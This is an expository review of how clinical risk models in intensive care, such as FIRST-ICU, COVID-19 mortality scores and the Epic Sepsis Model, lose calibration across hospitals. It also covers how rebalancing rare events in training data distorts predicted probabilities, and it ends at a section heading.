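Comparing the average predicted risk with the observed frequency would show whether the model under- or overestimated risk. Suppose 270 of 1,000 Amsterdam patients were receiving a vasopressor in the first predicted hour. If the average prediction was 20%, the expected number was 200 and the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 1.35, so the model underestimated risk. If the average prediction was 35%, the expected number was 350 and the ratio is 0.77, so the model overestimated risk.

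Both descriptions could also be partly right if the predictions were too extreme, which a calibration slope below 1 would indicate. The errors could differ in direction across the three needs, so each need requires its own O:E ratio, intercept and slope.

The discussion's explanation is also inconclusive, because higher prevalence need not lead to underestimation. FIRST-ICU's inputs include the treatments a patient is already receiving, so if more Amsterdam patients are on ventilators during the 12 observed hours, the model's predictions for them rise too. Overestimation is equally possible, since a model trained in Boston would predict too much ventilation if Amsterdam doctors took patients off ventilators sooner than Boston doctors.

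Some of the error may come from training rather than the move to Amsterdam. Aikodon and colleagues trained the model for hourly predictions using focal loss, which gives less weight to patients the model already predicts well and can distort probabilities.

Reporting the missing numbers is not difficult. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* (2026) tests a model developed on septic shock patients in MIMIC-IV in a second American database, eICU, and lists both calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope among its external validation measures. The model predicts recovery after a vasopressor has been started, so the study cannot show how well models predict the need for one.

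### Most of the AUC for ventilation comes from patients already on a ventilator

Most patients on a ventilator at the end of the observation period are still on one seven hours later, and most of the others are still off it. FIRST-ICU's AUC of 0.996 for invasive ventilation in the first predicted hour in Boston therefore does not necessarily mean that it can foresee almost every patient who will need a ventilator.

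Aikodon and colleagues built a second version of the model, which predicts whether a treatment will start, stop, stay on or stay off during a four-hour window. In their data for this version, treatments rarely started or stopped.

| | Stays off | Stays on | Stops | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 53.4% | 45.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Norepinephrine | 86.8% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
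| Phenylephrine | 92.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

A patient's invasive ventilation did not change in 98.4% of the windows, so a rule that predicts no change would perform very well. The last observed hour is hour 12 and the first predicted hour is hour 19. If changes continue at the same pace over those seven hours, about 2.1% of patients come off a ventilator and 0.7% go on one.

Under that assumption, dividing patients only by whether they were on a ventilator at hour 12 gives an AUC of about 0.97. Assigning each group its average risk gives a Brier score of about 0.027. FIRST-ICU's large network has a Brier score of 0.0258, which is only slightly better.

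The rule does much worse for norepinephrine, which doctors start and stop more often. The same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.058, compared with FIRST-ICU's 0.986 and 0.032. The model therefore seems to use more than the current treatment to predict vasopressor need.

Results from the second version of the model confirm that changes in ventilation are hard to predict. Aikodon and colleagues mainly report average precision, which is 1 for a state that the model identifies perfectly, and average it over the four states. A model that recognized "stays on" and "stays off" perfectly but was useless for "starts" and "stops" would score about 0.5. FIRST-ICU scored 0.516 for invasive ventilation, and the three older models they compared it with scored 0.48 to 0.50.

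Other models have similarly high AUCs for similar reasons. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for invasive ventilation, which had a prevalence of 43%. An outcome that common must include far more than ventilation that starts within the next few hours, which occurred in only 0.4% of FIRST-ICU's windows.

One solution is to make predictions only for patients who are not already receiving the treatment being predicted. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) does this when predicting the start of vasopressors or invasive ventilation within six hours.

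### Patients who had not started treatment

Aikodon and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a separate "cold-start" analysis of patients who did not receive a treatment during the 12 observed hours but received it during the six predicted hours. They conclude that the model detects early warning signs in these patients rather than extending existing treatments.

The analysis cannot support that conclusion, because it leaves out every patient who was never treated. A doctor wants to know which patients now breathing without a ventilator will need one. Everyone in the cold-start group needed one, so the analysis tests only whether the model can identify the hours they spent on it.

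The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the event, and recall is the share of events that the model flags. A model that ranks at random has an AUC-PR about equal to the prevalence of the event, so the AUC-PR should be read alongside the prevalence.

| | Cold-start cases | Average prevalence | Average AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
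| Boston, invasive ventilation | 147 | 76% | 0.868 |
| Boston, norepinephrine | 183 | 63% | 0.786 |
| Boston, phenylephrine | 171 | 57% | 0.667 |
| Amsterdam, vasopressors | 14,738 | 71% | 0.730 |
| Amsterdam, ventilation | 5,143 | 74% | 0.755 |
| Amsterdam, inotropes | 1,952 | 78% | 0.786 |

In Boston the AUC-PR was 0.10 to 0.16 above the prevalence, a modest improvement on chance. In Amsterdam it was only 0.01 to 0.02 above, so the model was barely better than chance at telling hours with treatment from hours without.

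The large Amsterdam sample gives narrow confidence intervals, which Aikodon and colleagues regard as confirmation, but the intervals surround a value close to chance. The 14,738 vasopressor cases outnumber the 12,603 admissions, so they must be time windows, with several from some patients. If the bootstrap treated these windows as independent, the intervals are too narrow.

The AUC-PR rose over the six predicted hours, for example from 0.61 to 0.84 for vasopressors in Amsterdam. Aikodon and colleagues attribute the increases to signs of deterioration that become clearer as treatment approaches. A simpler explanation is that more patients have started treatment by the later hours, which raises the AUC-PR even for random predictions.

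Neither analysis shows whether the probabilities are right for untreated patients. The methods section lists the Brier score for the cold-start group, but the tables give only the AUC-PR, and the main text has no calibration result for patients not yet on a treatment. A calibration curve would have to include all patients without the treatment at hour 12, not only the cold-start group, because doctors treated everyone in that group.

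A serious error in this group could go unnoticed in the results for all patients, which include those who were already on a ventilator and mostly stayed on it. Among patients off the ventilator at the start of a four-hour window, about 0.7% went on one. A model that predicted 3% for all of them would overestimate their risk fourfold, but the error would raise the Brier score for the whole cohort by only about 0.0003, from 0.0258 to 0.0261.

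### When "need" means "given"

FIRST-ICU's records show which treatments patients received, so "vasopressor need" means that a doctor gave a vasopressor. This label is wrong for patients who needed one but did not get it, and for patients who got one unnecessarily. The model's probabilities therefore reflect doctors' treatment decisions as well as patients' conditions.

Prescribing habits differed enormously between the two cities. The table shows the share of admissions in which patients received each drug.

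| | Boston | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Phenylephrine | 37.4% | 0.2% |
| Norepinephrine | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| Dopamine | 3.7% | 27.5% |
| Dobutamine | 2.0% | 9.6% |

A model that gave Amsterdam patients Boston's phenylephrine probabilities would be wrong for nearly all of those with a high prediction, even if it described their illness perfectly. Merging the drugs into one vasopressor category solves this part of the problem, and is reasonable because patients in shock need higher blood pressure whichever drug their doctors prefer.

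Merging does not correct for differences in when doctors start treatment. Suppose one hospital starts a vasopressor when the mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) falls below 65 mmHg, and another waits until it falls below 60. A patient at 62 mmHg would receive the drug only in the first hospital, so a model trained there would overestimate the probability of treatment in the second, even for patients in the same condition.

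Doctors do not apply such rules uniformly. Koebe and colleagues found that doctors in Boston often started treatment when the last recorded pressure was above the usual limit of 65 mmHg. In the two hours before a window in which treatment started, the median last reading was 67 mmHg. Koebe and colleagues suggest that doctors also consider the trend in blood pressure, the patient's history and their own judgment. These can all differ between hospitals.

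Some researchers therefore define need by the patient's condition. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), one criterion for a vasopressor is low blood pressure from sepsis that persists after initial fluids, and another is shock with the two most recent blood pressure readings below 65 mmHg. The criteria for invasive ventilation include very low oxygen levels despite maximum oxygen treatment.

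This definition is easier to apply consistently in both cities, but it can miss patients who needed a vasopressor. If a doctor starts the drug early, the patient's pressure may never fall below 65, and the patient would count as never having needed the drug. The record cannot show whether the pressure would have fallen without treatment.

Models that predict complications also depend on what doctors do. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) points out that a risk score includes hidden assumptions about the treatments a patient is likely to receive, based on practice in the training hospital. The paper proposes predicting those treatments alongside the risk, so that a doctor can compare the assumptions with the actual plan.

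### Measurement habits

Doctors' habits can enter a model through its inputs as well as through the outcome it predicts. Nurses and doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so a test order can predict treatment regardless of the result. Such features work well until the model moves to a hospital with different habits.

Researchers measured this effect for vasopressors in 2021. They used 12,999 ICU admissions from the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC databases, and 2,137 ICU admissions and 59,750 general admissions from a hospital system in Memphis, Tennessee. They excluded patients who received a vasopressor in the first six hours, then fitted logistic regressions to predict vasopressor starts between 1 and 12 hours ahead.

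The regressions used the patient's age, the latest values of 30 vital signs and laboratory tests, and 35 yes-or-no indicators of whether staff had taken a measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at any time.

At the hospital that supplied the training data, models that used both indicators and measured values always did best. In Boston, models with only the indicators ranked patients about as well as models with only the measured values when treatment started less than six hours later. In Memphis, the Boston model with only indicators was often no better than chance.

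Blood tests for lactate, which rises when the body's tissues lack oxygen, show how such a difference can arise. In the Boston ICU, 85% of the patients who later received a vasopressor had a lactate test in the first 24 hours, compared with 63% of the others. Testing was much less common in the Memphis ICU, where the figures were 20% and 10%.

The Boston model usually ranked patients in Memphis better when the researchers trained it on both measured values and indicators, then ignored the indicators, than when they trained it on measured values alone. One likely reason is that the indicators accounted for the effect of local habits during training. The model trained without them learned an implausible relationship between blood pressure and risk, while the combined model learned the expected one. For models trained in Memphis, the benefit was unclear.

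These results concern how well the model ranks patients. Dropping 35 terms from a logistic regression also changes every patient's predicted odds, so a hospital using this method would need to re-estimate at least the intercept before trusting the probabilities.

FIRST-ICU averages all measurements within an hour, so it doesn't use how often staff took them. Aikodon and colleagues suggest adding this, since frequent blood tests are a sign that staff are concerned. The Boston and Memphis results suggest that the change would improve the model in Boston and could make it worse in Amsterdam. Similarly, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison of MIMIC-IV and eICU that links such features to larger differences between databases in predicting death from sepsis.

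Vent.io, a ventilation model from San Diego, uses how long ago each of 50 measurements was taken. Lam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*, tested it only on patients who were not yet on a ventilator. Its AUC was 0.908 in San Diego and 0.73 on MIMIC-IV. Differences in measurement habits may explain part of the drop, but the patients also differed, as did the hospitals' choices of whom to ventilate.

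The hospital monitors Vent.io by its AUC and retrains the model if the AUC falls below 0.85. Retraining on MIMIC-IV data raised the AUC on that dataset to 0.873. Doubling every predicted risk would not change the AUC, so this monitoring would not detect it.

### Calibration of ventilation models in more than one database

Few studies report how well predictions of new ventilation are calibrated in several cohorts. Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *RMS*, built models with data from 55,858 ICU admissions in Bern, Switzerland. One predicts whether a patient who is not on a ventilator will need one in the next 24 hours. The researchers describe it as well calibrated, and its AUC in Bern was 0.914. FIRST-ICU's AUC was much higher, at 0.996, but its prediction task was easier and less useful.

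For Amsterdam, Hüser and colleagues report precision and recall for two other models in the set. The first predicts respiratory failure, which they define by the level of oxygen in the blood relative to the oxygen breathed in. It worked nearly as well in Amsterdam as in Bern, and retraining it on Dutch data did not improve it significantly. The model left out medications. A version that included them was slightly better in Bern but much worse in Amsterdam, where doctors used diuretics, heparin and the sedative propofol differently.

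The second model predicts whether a patient will need the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. It too failed to transfer until the researchers left out medications. The results suggest that models transfer best when they predict a patient's condition from measurements of that condition. But the results don't show whether the probabilities remained correct in Amsterdam, because precision and recall can stay the same while every prediction is too high.

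Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, report how well predictions of new invasive ventilation were calibrated in two outside databases. They trained their model, TWICE, on the ICU records of 127,332 patients from Mass General Brigham, another health system in the Boston area. The model generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record from 24 hours after ICU admission. The predicted risk of an event is the share of continuations in which it happens, so a patient who goes on a ventilator in 5 of the 50 has a predicted risk of 10%.

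The researchers tested TWICE, without retraining it, on 5,000 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV and 5,000 from eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. They excluded patients already on a ventilator from the predictions of ventilator need.

| | Prevalence | Brier score | Null Brier score | Scaled Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3.6% | 0.035 | 0.0347 | about 0 | 0.026 |
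| eICU | 2.1% | 0.034 | 0.0206 | −0.65 | 0.064 |

The two Brier scores are almost equal, and both meet FIRST-ICU's standard of 0.035, allowing for rounding. But the predictions were no better than giving everyone a risk of 3.6% in MIMIC-IV, and much worse than giving everyone 2.1% in eICU. Over all the outcomes Lyu and colleagues tested, TWICE matched the best conventional model by AUC on MIMIC-IV and outperformed it on eICU.

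In eICU, the ECE is large enough to show that TWICE predicted too much ventilation on average. Only 2.1% of the patients went on a ventilator, so predictions that were too low can account for at most 2.1 points of the 6.4-point ECE, and at least 4.3 points must come from predictions that were too high. The average predicted risk was therefore at least 4.3%, about twice the observed rate. In MIMIC-IV, the ECE of 2.6 points is smaller than the prevalence, so the same reasoning cannot show whether TWICE predicted too much ventilation or too little.

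The overestimation in eICU has several possible causes. The eICU records date from 2014 and 2015, while the training data began in 2017, and the hospitals may have had different rules for starting ventilation. The converted records also lacked some of the inputs used to train TWICE, including diagnoses and orders for procedures and scans.

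## COVID-19 death-risk models tested across hospitals and countries

FIRST-ICU's developers tested it in one city outside Boston. A single outside test can't show how much a model's performance varies between hospitals. COVID-19 models provide better evidence on this because, by January 2021, researchers had published 39 models that predict death soon after a COVID-19 diagnosis, and hospitals in many countries had patient records on which to test them.

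In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight of these models on 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries (one passage of the paper gives 46,701). The patients entered hospital between November 2019 and April 2021, and about 35% died. The researchers divided the data into 27 clusters, most of which covered a single hospital or country.

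Mexico supplied 60% of the patients and 79% of the deaths, so a single analysis of all the patients would mostly have reflected performance in Mexico. The researchers calculated the AUC, O:E ratio and calibration slope separately in each cluster, then combined the 27 sets of results in a meta-analysis. This gives a confidence interval for each average and also a prediction interval, which a hospital considering the model needs because it estimates the range of results to expect in one new cluster.

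### Pooled results and prediction intervals

The table lists the four models with the highest AUCs, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets. The 4C Mortality Score comes from 260 British hospitals and uses age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs and two blood tests. The other three models come from China and are named after their developers. Wang's clinical model uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease, while the Xie and Hu models combine age with laboratory values or oxygen levels.

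| Model | Clusters | AUC | O:E ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86) | 0.71 (0.21 to 2.39) | 1.22 (0.63 to 1.80) |
| Wang clinical | 24 | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.87) | 0.65 (0.23 to 1.89) | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) |
| Xie | 9 | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.86) | 0.96 (0.21 to 4.28) | 0.45 (−0.07 to 0.96) |
| Hu | 16 | 0.74 (0.41 to 0.92) | 0.61 (0.15 to 2.48) | 0.32 (−0.34 to 0.98) |

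Across the eight models, the pooled AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, the calibration slope from 0.22 to 1.22, and the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio from 0.18 to 2.59.

The 4C score would probably rank patients reasonably well in a new hospital, since even the lower end of its AUC interval is 0.72. Its predicted risks are much less dependable. If the score predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the actual number could plausibly be between 21 and 239. This interval is a rough estimate because it comes from only six clusters.

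The Xie model has the best pooled O:E ratio, 0.96, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Its prediction interval runs from about a fifth as many deaths as predicted to more than four times as many. In an analysis that adjusted for country, seven of the eight models underestimated deaths in some countries and overestimated them in others.

Two features of the study affect the averages more than the variation. No dataset had all the predictors, so each model was tested on a different set of clusters. The developers of the Wang model had not published its intercept, so de Jong and colleagues had to approximate it from a printed chart. An error in that estimate would move the O:E ratio in the same direction everywhere, which could partly explain the pooled ratio of 0.65 but not the spread from 0.23 to 1.89.

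### The same model in poorer countries

A second study, *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* (Damen, Arshi and colleagues, 2024), tested the Wang model on World Health Organization records of 11,338 patients from nine low- and middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Zimbabwe and India. The researchers could test only four of the 144 eligible models. They dropped 94 because the records lacked the necessary predictors, such as blood tests or scans.

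The Wang model's AUC and slope were similar to those in the earlier study (0.76 versus 0.77 and 0.55 versus 0.50). But its O:E ratio was 1.32 instead of 0.65, so on average it predicted too few deaths rather than too many. The confidence interval, 0.82 to 2.12, includes 1, so this underestimation could be due to chance. The prediction interval was again very wide, from 0.35 to 4.99.

The patients' median age was 43, and 9.4% of them died, although a model based mainly on age predicts few deaths among people that young. Damen and colleagues list possible reasons for high death rates in these countries, including shortages of intensive care units, laboratories and staff, none of which the model uses as predictors.

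The slope of about 0.5 in both studies is a sign of overfitting. The Wang model was developed with data on 296 patients, only 19 of whom died. Correcting only for a slope of 0.5 changes a prediction of 90% to 75% and one of 10% to 25%. The prediction interval for the slope was fairly narrow in both studies, which suggests that one slope correction would work almost everywhere. The average level of risk would still need a separate correction in each place.

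### Why a shift in baseline odds changes only the intercept

The O:E ratios of these models varied far more than their AUCs. A simple kind of difference between hospitals has this effect. Suppose a model's predicted risk p is correct for every patient in the hospital where researchers developed it. In a second hospital, every patient's odds of dying are higher by the same factor. If δ is the logarithm of that factor, the true risk q in the second hospital is

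logit(q) = δ + logit(p)

This has the same form as the regression for the calibration intercept, a + logit(p), so a = δ. It also matches the regression for the slope, c + b × logit(p), with c = δ and b = 1. The shift therefore changes the intercept but leaves the slope at its ideal value of 1.

The AUC hardly changes, because adding a constant to every logit keeps the patients in the same order. It can change slightly because different patients now have the event. In the model A example from the first section, 600 patients have a true risk of 5%, 300 have 20% and 100 have 60%. Doubling everyone's odds raises these risks to 9.5%, 33% and 75%, and the expected number of events from 150 to 232. The O:E ratio is now 1.55 and the intercept is ln 2 = 0.69, but the AUC falls only from 0.78 to 0.77.

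The AUC does not change if the second hospital has a larger share of patients who will have the event, and the patients with and without the event otherwise resemble those in the first hospital. The odds of the event for patients with the same characteristics differ between the hospitals by a constant factor, but the AUC compares one group with the other, so their relative sizes don't matter.

### Where the differences come from

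Differences in death rates between hospitals make a model miscalibrated only when its predictors fail to account for them. If one hospital's patients are older and the model estimates the effect of age correctly, its predictions rise along with the death rate. But some of the COVID-19 clusters had patients of almost the same average age and very different death rates.

| Cluster | Patients | Mean age | Men | Died |
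|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska Institute, Sweden | 1,670 | 57.3 | 59% | 11.6% |
| King's College Hospital, Britain | 2,400 | 59.8 | 55% | 12.3% |
| Mexico, national data | 28,176 | 58.6 | 60% | 46.1% |
| Tongji Hospital, China | 332 | 59.0 | 60% | 46.7% |

If a model predicted an average risk of 20% in both Sweden and Mexico, its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio would be 0.58 in Sweden and 2.3 in Mexico. The odds of death were about 6.5 times as high in Mexico as in Sweden, a difference of 1.9 in log-odds, which is too large for age and sex to explain.

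One likely explanation is that some hospitals' patients are sicker in ways the model does not include. A hospital that admits only people who are struggling to breathe will have a higher death rate than one that also admits mild cases, even if the patients have the same age and medical history. If the extra severity is similar for all patients, it shifts the baseline odds as described above. Models that include oxygen levels or breathing rate can account for part of this severity.

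Predicted risks also reflect the standard of care in the hospitals where a model was developed, so a hospital with more staff or ventilators may have fewer deaths than predicted. The Tongji patients entered hospital in January and February 2020, when doctors had almost no experience with the disease, while King's College Hospital was still adding patients in March 2021. All eight models date from the first waves of the pandemic, mostly before vaccination.

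Case mix, the make-up of a cohort, also affects discrimination. When patients are similar, their predicted risks are close together and the model has more difficulty ranking them. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the outside patients being more alike. Case mix can also worsen calibration if a model misjudges risk for one type of patient and the new hospital has more patients of that type.

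Hospitals may also record the predictors differently. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumors, clinicians recorded anywhere from about 0 to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. A survey found that some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy. Even measuring a predictor more carefully than a model's developers did can make the model perform worse.

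Outcome definitions matter most for conditions without a clear boundary. Death is easy to record, although death in hospital and death within 30 days are slightly different outcomes. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, has several official definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool built into many American hospitals' record systems.

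| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| ASE | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The patients and predictions were identical, but 2.5 times as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1, so the O:E ratio would also be 2.5 times as high. The calibration error was lowest for Sepsis-3, the definition used in the model's training data. The AUC was highest for SEP-1, so a hospital that compared definitions by AUC would choose the one with the worst calibration.

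### Innsbruck: more disease, but risks still too high

Prevalence alone does not always predict the direction of miscalibration. A model would be expected to overestimate risk where the disease is rarer than in its development data, and underestimate it where the disease is more common. This rule fails for the model for blocked coronary arteries from the first section. In its development data, 31% of patients had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck, so the rule predicts underestimation and a positive intercept.

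The intercept was −1.04, so the odds of disease were about 35% of what the model predicted. Together with the slope of 0.63 and the AUC of 0.69, this implies an average predicted risk of roughly 65%, compared with an observed 44%.

A logistic regression's average prediction normally matches the prevalence in its development data, which was 31% here. The average prediction could have doubled in Innsbruck only if the patients there had much riskier predictor values or if doctors recorded the predictors differently. The slope suggests that the model gave its predictors too much weight, which would make it overestimate risk in a group with riskier values even if the baseline odds were the same.

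Van Calster and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a model developed in a high-incidence setting "may" overestimate risk in a low-incidence one. This is the usual rule, and it applies when the predictors fail to explain the difference in incidence and the model has no other problems.

### Choosing a model by its outcome rate

A hospital that can't recalibrate a model may still be able to choose among published ones. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the model whose development cohort had an outcome rate closest to the hospital's own. They tested the idea with patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. At the five hospitals with patients who had no chemotherapy after surgery, the share of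 these patients who were free of recurrence after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins to 62% in Graz.

The researchers trained models on each hospital's patients and tested them on patients from every other hospital. Calibration was better when recurrence-free survival was more similar at the two hospitals. The rank correlation between the difference in survival and the integrated calibration index (ICI) was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. The Johns Hopkins models had an ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was about as common as at Johns Hopkins, but almost 0.35 in Graz. Testing them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have made them look widely usable.

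Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Models from Johns Hopkins predict an average recurrence risk of about 78% unless the new patients' predictors are very different from those of the Johns Hopkins patients. In Graz the observed risk was 38%, and the ICI cannot be much smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate. The p-values below 0.001 overstate the evidence because the 20 pairs of surgery-only cohorts come from five hospitals. The ICIs in the smaller cohorts, one of which had 117 patients, are biased somewhat upward by the small sample size.

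The method is still useful because it needs only a published outcome rate and the hospital's own rate. But a hospital that knows its outcome rate and has its patients' predictor values can usually do better by adjusting the intercept of any of the models.

A model can be of little use at a new hospital even if the outcome rate is similar. Graz and the Cleveland Clinic both had low recurrence rates, and the Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland. But it gave nearly every patient a risk between 20% and 45%, and had almost the same net benefit as treating everyone.

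Bertsimas and colleagues also tried to make models generalize better by giving more weight to training patients whose risks resembled those in a published meta-analysis. Weighting by risk improved average calibration for four of the five surgery-plus-chemotherapy training cohorts, and one of their two weighting methods did so for three of the five surgery-only cohorts. The C-index barely changed.

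### How often researchers test intensive care scores elsewhere

Few intensive care studies test a model on many outside cohorts. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in ICU patients. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model on patients from another hospital, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. Seventy of the 84 used MIMIC or eICU, the two American databases from the previous section, so much of what researchers know about how these models perform at other hospitals comes from the same two datasets.

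The AUC fell by 0.037 on average in the outside data (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Rockenschaub and colleagues take such increases as a sign that the two groups of patients differed.

The review does not report how many of the 84 studies tested calibration in the outside data. All but two studies reported the AUC. The other common measures it lists are sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, positive predictive value and the F1 score, none of which measures calibration. An earlier version of the review, *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2023), notes that other reviews of models for sepsis and kidney injury found that researchers neglected calibration. It also describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the AUC fell only slightly in a new hospital, but the predictions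 scored worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

Researchers in Michigan tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of them with sepsis, and found that it ranked patients poorly (AUC 0.63) and was poorly calibrated. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had it. Epic's own results differed partly because of how it defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes, which one of the researchers considered imprecise. Epic's second version, which each hospital system retrains on its own patients, ranks better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong,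 Currey and colleagues, 2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so hospitals cannot share a threshold. The scores also cannot be read as probabilities, since only 25% of the patients who reached the threshold of 37 had sepsis.

### Is a model ever validated once and for all?

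Van Calster and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. They would drop the phrase "externally valid". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide in the BMJ, warns that people wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use, although many models that have undergone validation perform poorly, more often in calibration than in discrimination.

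Van Calster and colleagues say that good results with little variation across tens of recent, varied cohorts would be reassuring. Even then, they say, a model wouldn't be guaranteed to perform well in the next hospital. No finding about future patients can offer that guarantee, so its absence can't help a hospital choose between models. A prediction interval is more useful because it estimates how much a new result is likely to differ from the old ones.

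Discrimination can differ little between sites. The 4C score's AUC would probably stay between 0.72 and 0.86 in a new cluster. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reported that Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's hospitals, had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96 in 205,005 visits to community emergency departments. Someone who only needs to rank patients by risk could reasonably rely on such evidence in similar hospitals.

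A model can also stay well calibrated within one health system, as QRISK2 largely did in British general practices. Those practices share a health service and a way of keeping records, and they supplied data from the same period, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would be calibrated in other countries or later decades.

The Wang model had almost the same AUC in two large international studies, but on average it predicted too many deaths in one and too few in the other. A new hospital could not have known from earlier validations, however many there were, which error to expect.

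A hospital can answer that question with a fairly small sample of its own patients. If 100 of 500 patients die, it can estimate the 4C score's calibration intercept to within about 0.25, which puts the odds within about 30% of the true value. The international prediction interval for the score's O:E ratio, by contrast, covers an elevenfold range. The local estimate applies only to patients like those in the sample, and de Jong and colleagues expect hospitals will need to update it regularly as the virus and its treatment change.

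## Rebalancing rare events in training data

A difference in baseline odds between two hospitals shifts a model's calibration intercept but hardly affects its ranking of patients. Developers often cause the same kind of shift by changing the share of events in the training data.

They do it because most of the events that doctors want to predict are rare. If 1.8% of patients have an event, a rule that predicts no event for anyone is right 98.2% of the time. A good risk model may also give nearly every patient a risk below 50%, so with a 50% threshold it flags almost nobody. Machine-learning researchers call this the class imbalance problem, and many respond by making events and non-events equally common in training. They have four main ways to do so:

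- Random undersampling discards non-events at random.
- Random oversampling adds copies of patients who had the event.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients with the event. It picks a patient who had the event and one of the most similar patients who also had it, then places a new patient at a random point between them. From patients aged 60 and 70, it might create one aged 66.
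- Class weights leave the data unchanged but make errors on events count more during training.

These methods are very common. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper, half of them from outside computer science. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found 131 surgical prediction studies in which the rarer outcome had a prevalence below 20%, and 45 that resampled their data.

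### How far the probabilities move

Take N patients with the same characteristics and a true risk q. On average, qN of them have the event and (1 − q)N do not. If the developer keeps all the events but only a fraction b of the non-events, the odds of the event in the remaining data are

qN / (b(1 − q)N) = (1/b) × q/(1 − q)

A model that fits the remaining data well will therefore multiply every patient's odds by 1/b.

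Suppose 1,800 of 100,000 patients have an event, a prevalence of 1.8%. To balance the data, the developer keeps 1,800 of the 98,200 non-events, so b is 0.0183 and 1/b is about 55.

| True risk | Prediction after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1.8% | 50% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 20% | 93% |

The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC does not change. The log-odds of every prediction rise by ln 55, or 4.0, which gives a calibration intercept of −4.0 and a slope of 1. Balancing to one event for every four non-events inflates predictions less, but a patient with a true risk of 1.8% still gets a prediction of 20%.

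Copying each event 55 times changes the odds by the same factor. So does a class weight. For patients with a true risk q, a model with an event weight of w minimizes the average loss

−w q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q), where p is the prediction, q is the true risk and w is the weight on cases relative to non-cases. The weighting therefore multiplies the odds by w. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model with weights of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else. Here w is 124, so a person with a risk of 1 in 125 would get a prediction of 50%.

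In theory, giving an event more weight in training has the same effect as including extra copies of it, so the predicted probabilities need the same correction as after oversampling. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital warning system for an event with a prevalence of 4.4%. Its developers avoided oversampling because it would distort the event rate, but they gave events a weight of about 22, which should cause the same distortion.

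### A demonstration with ovarian tumors

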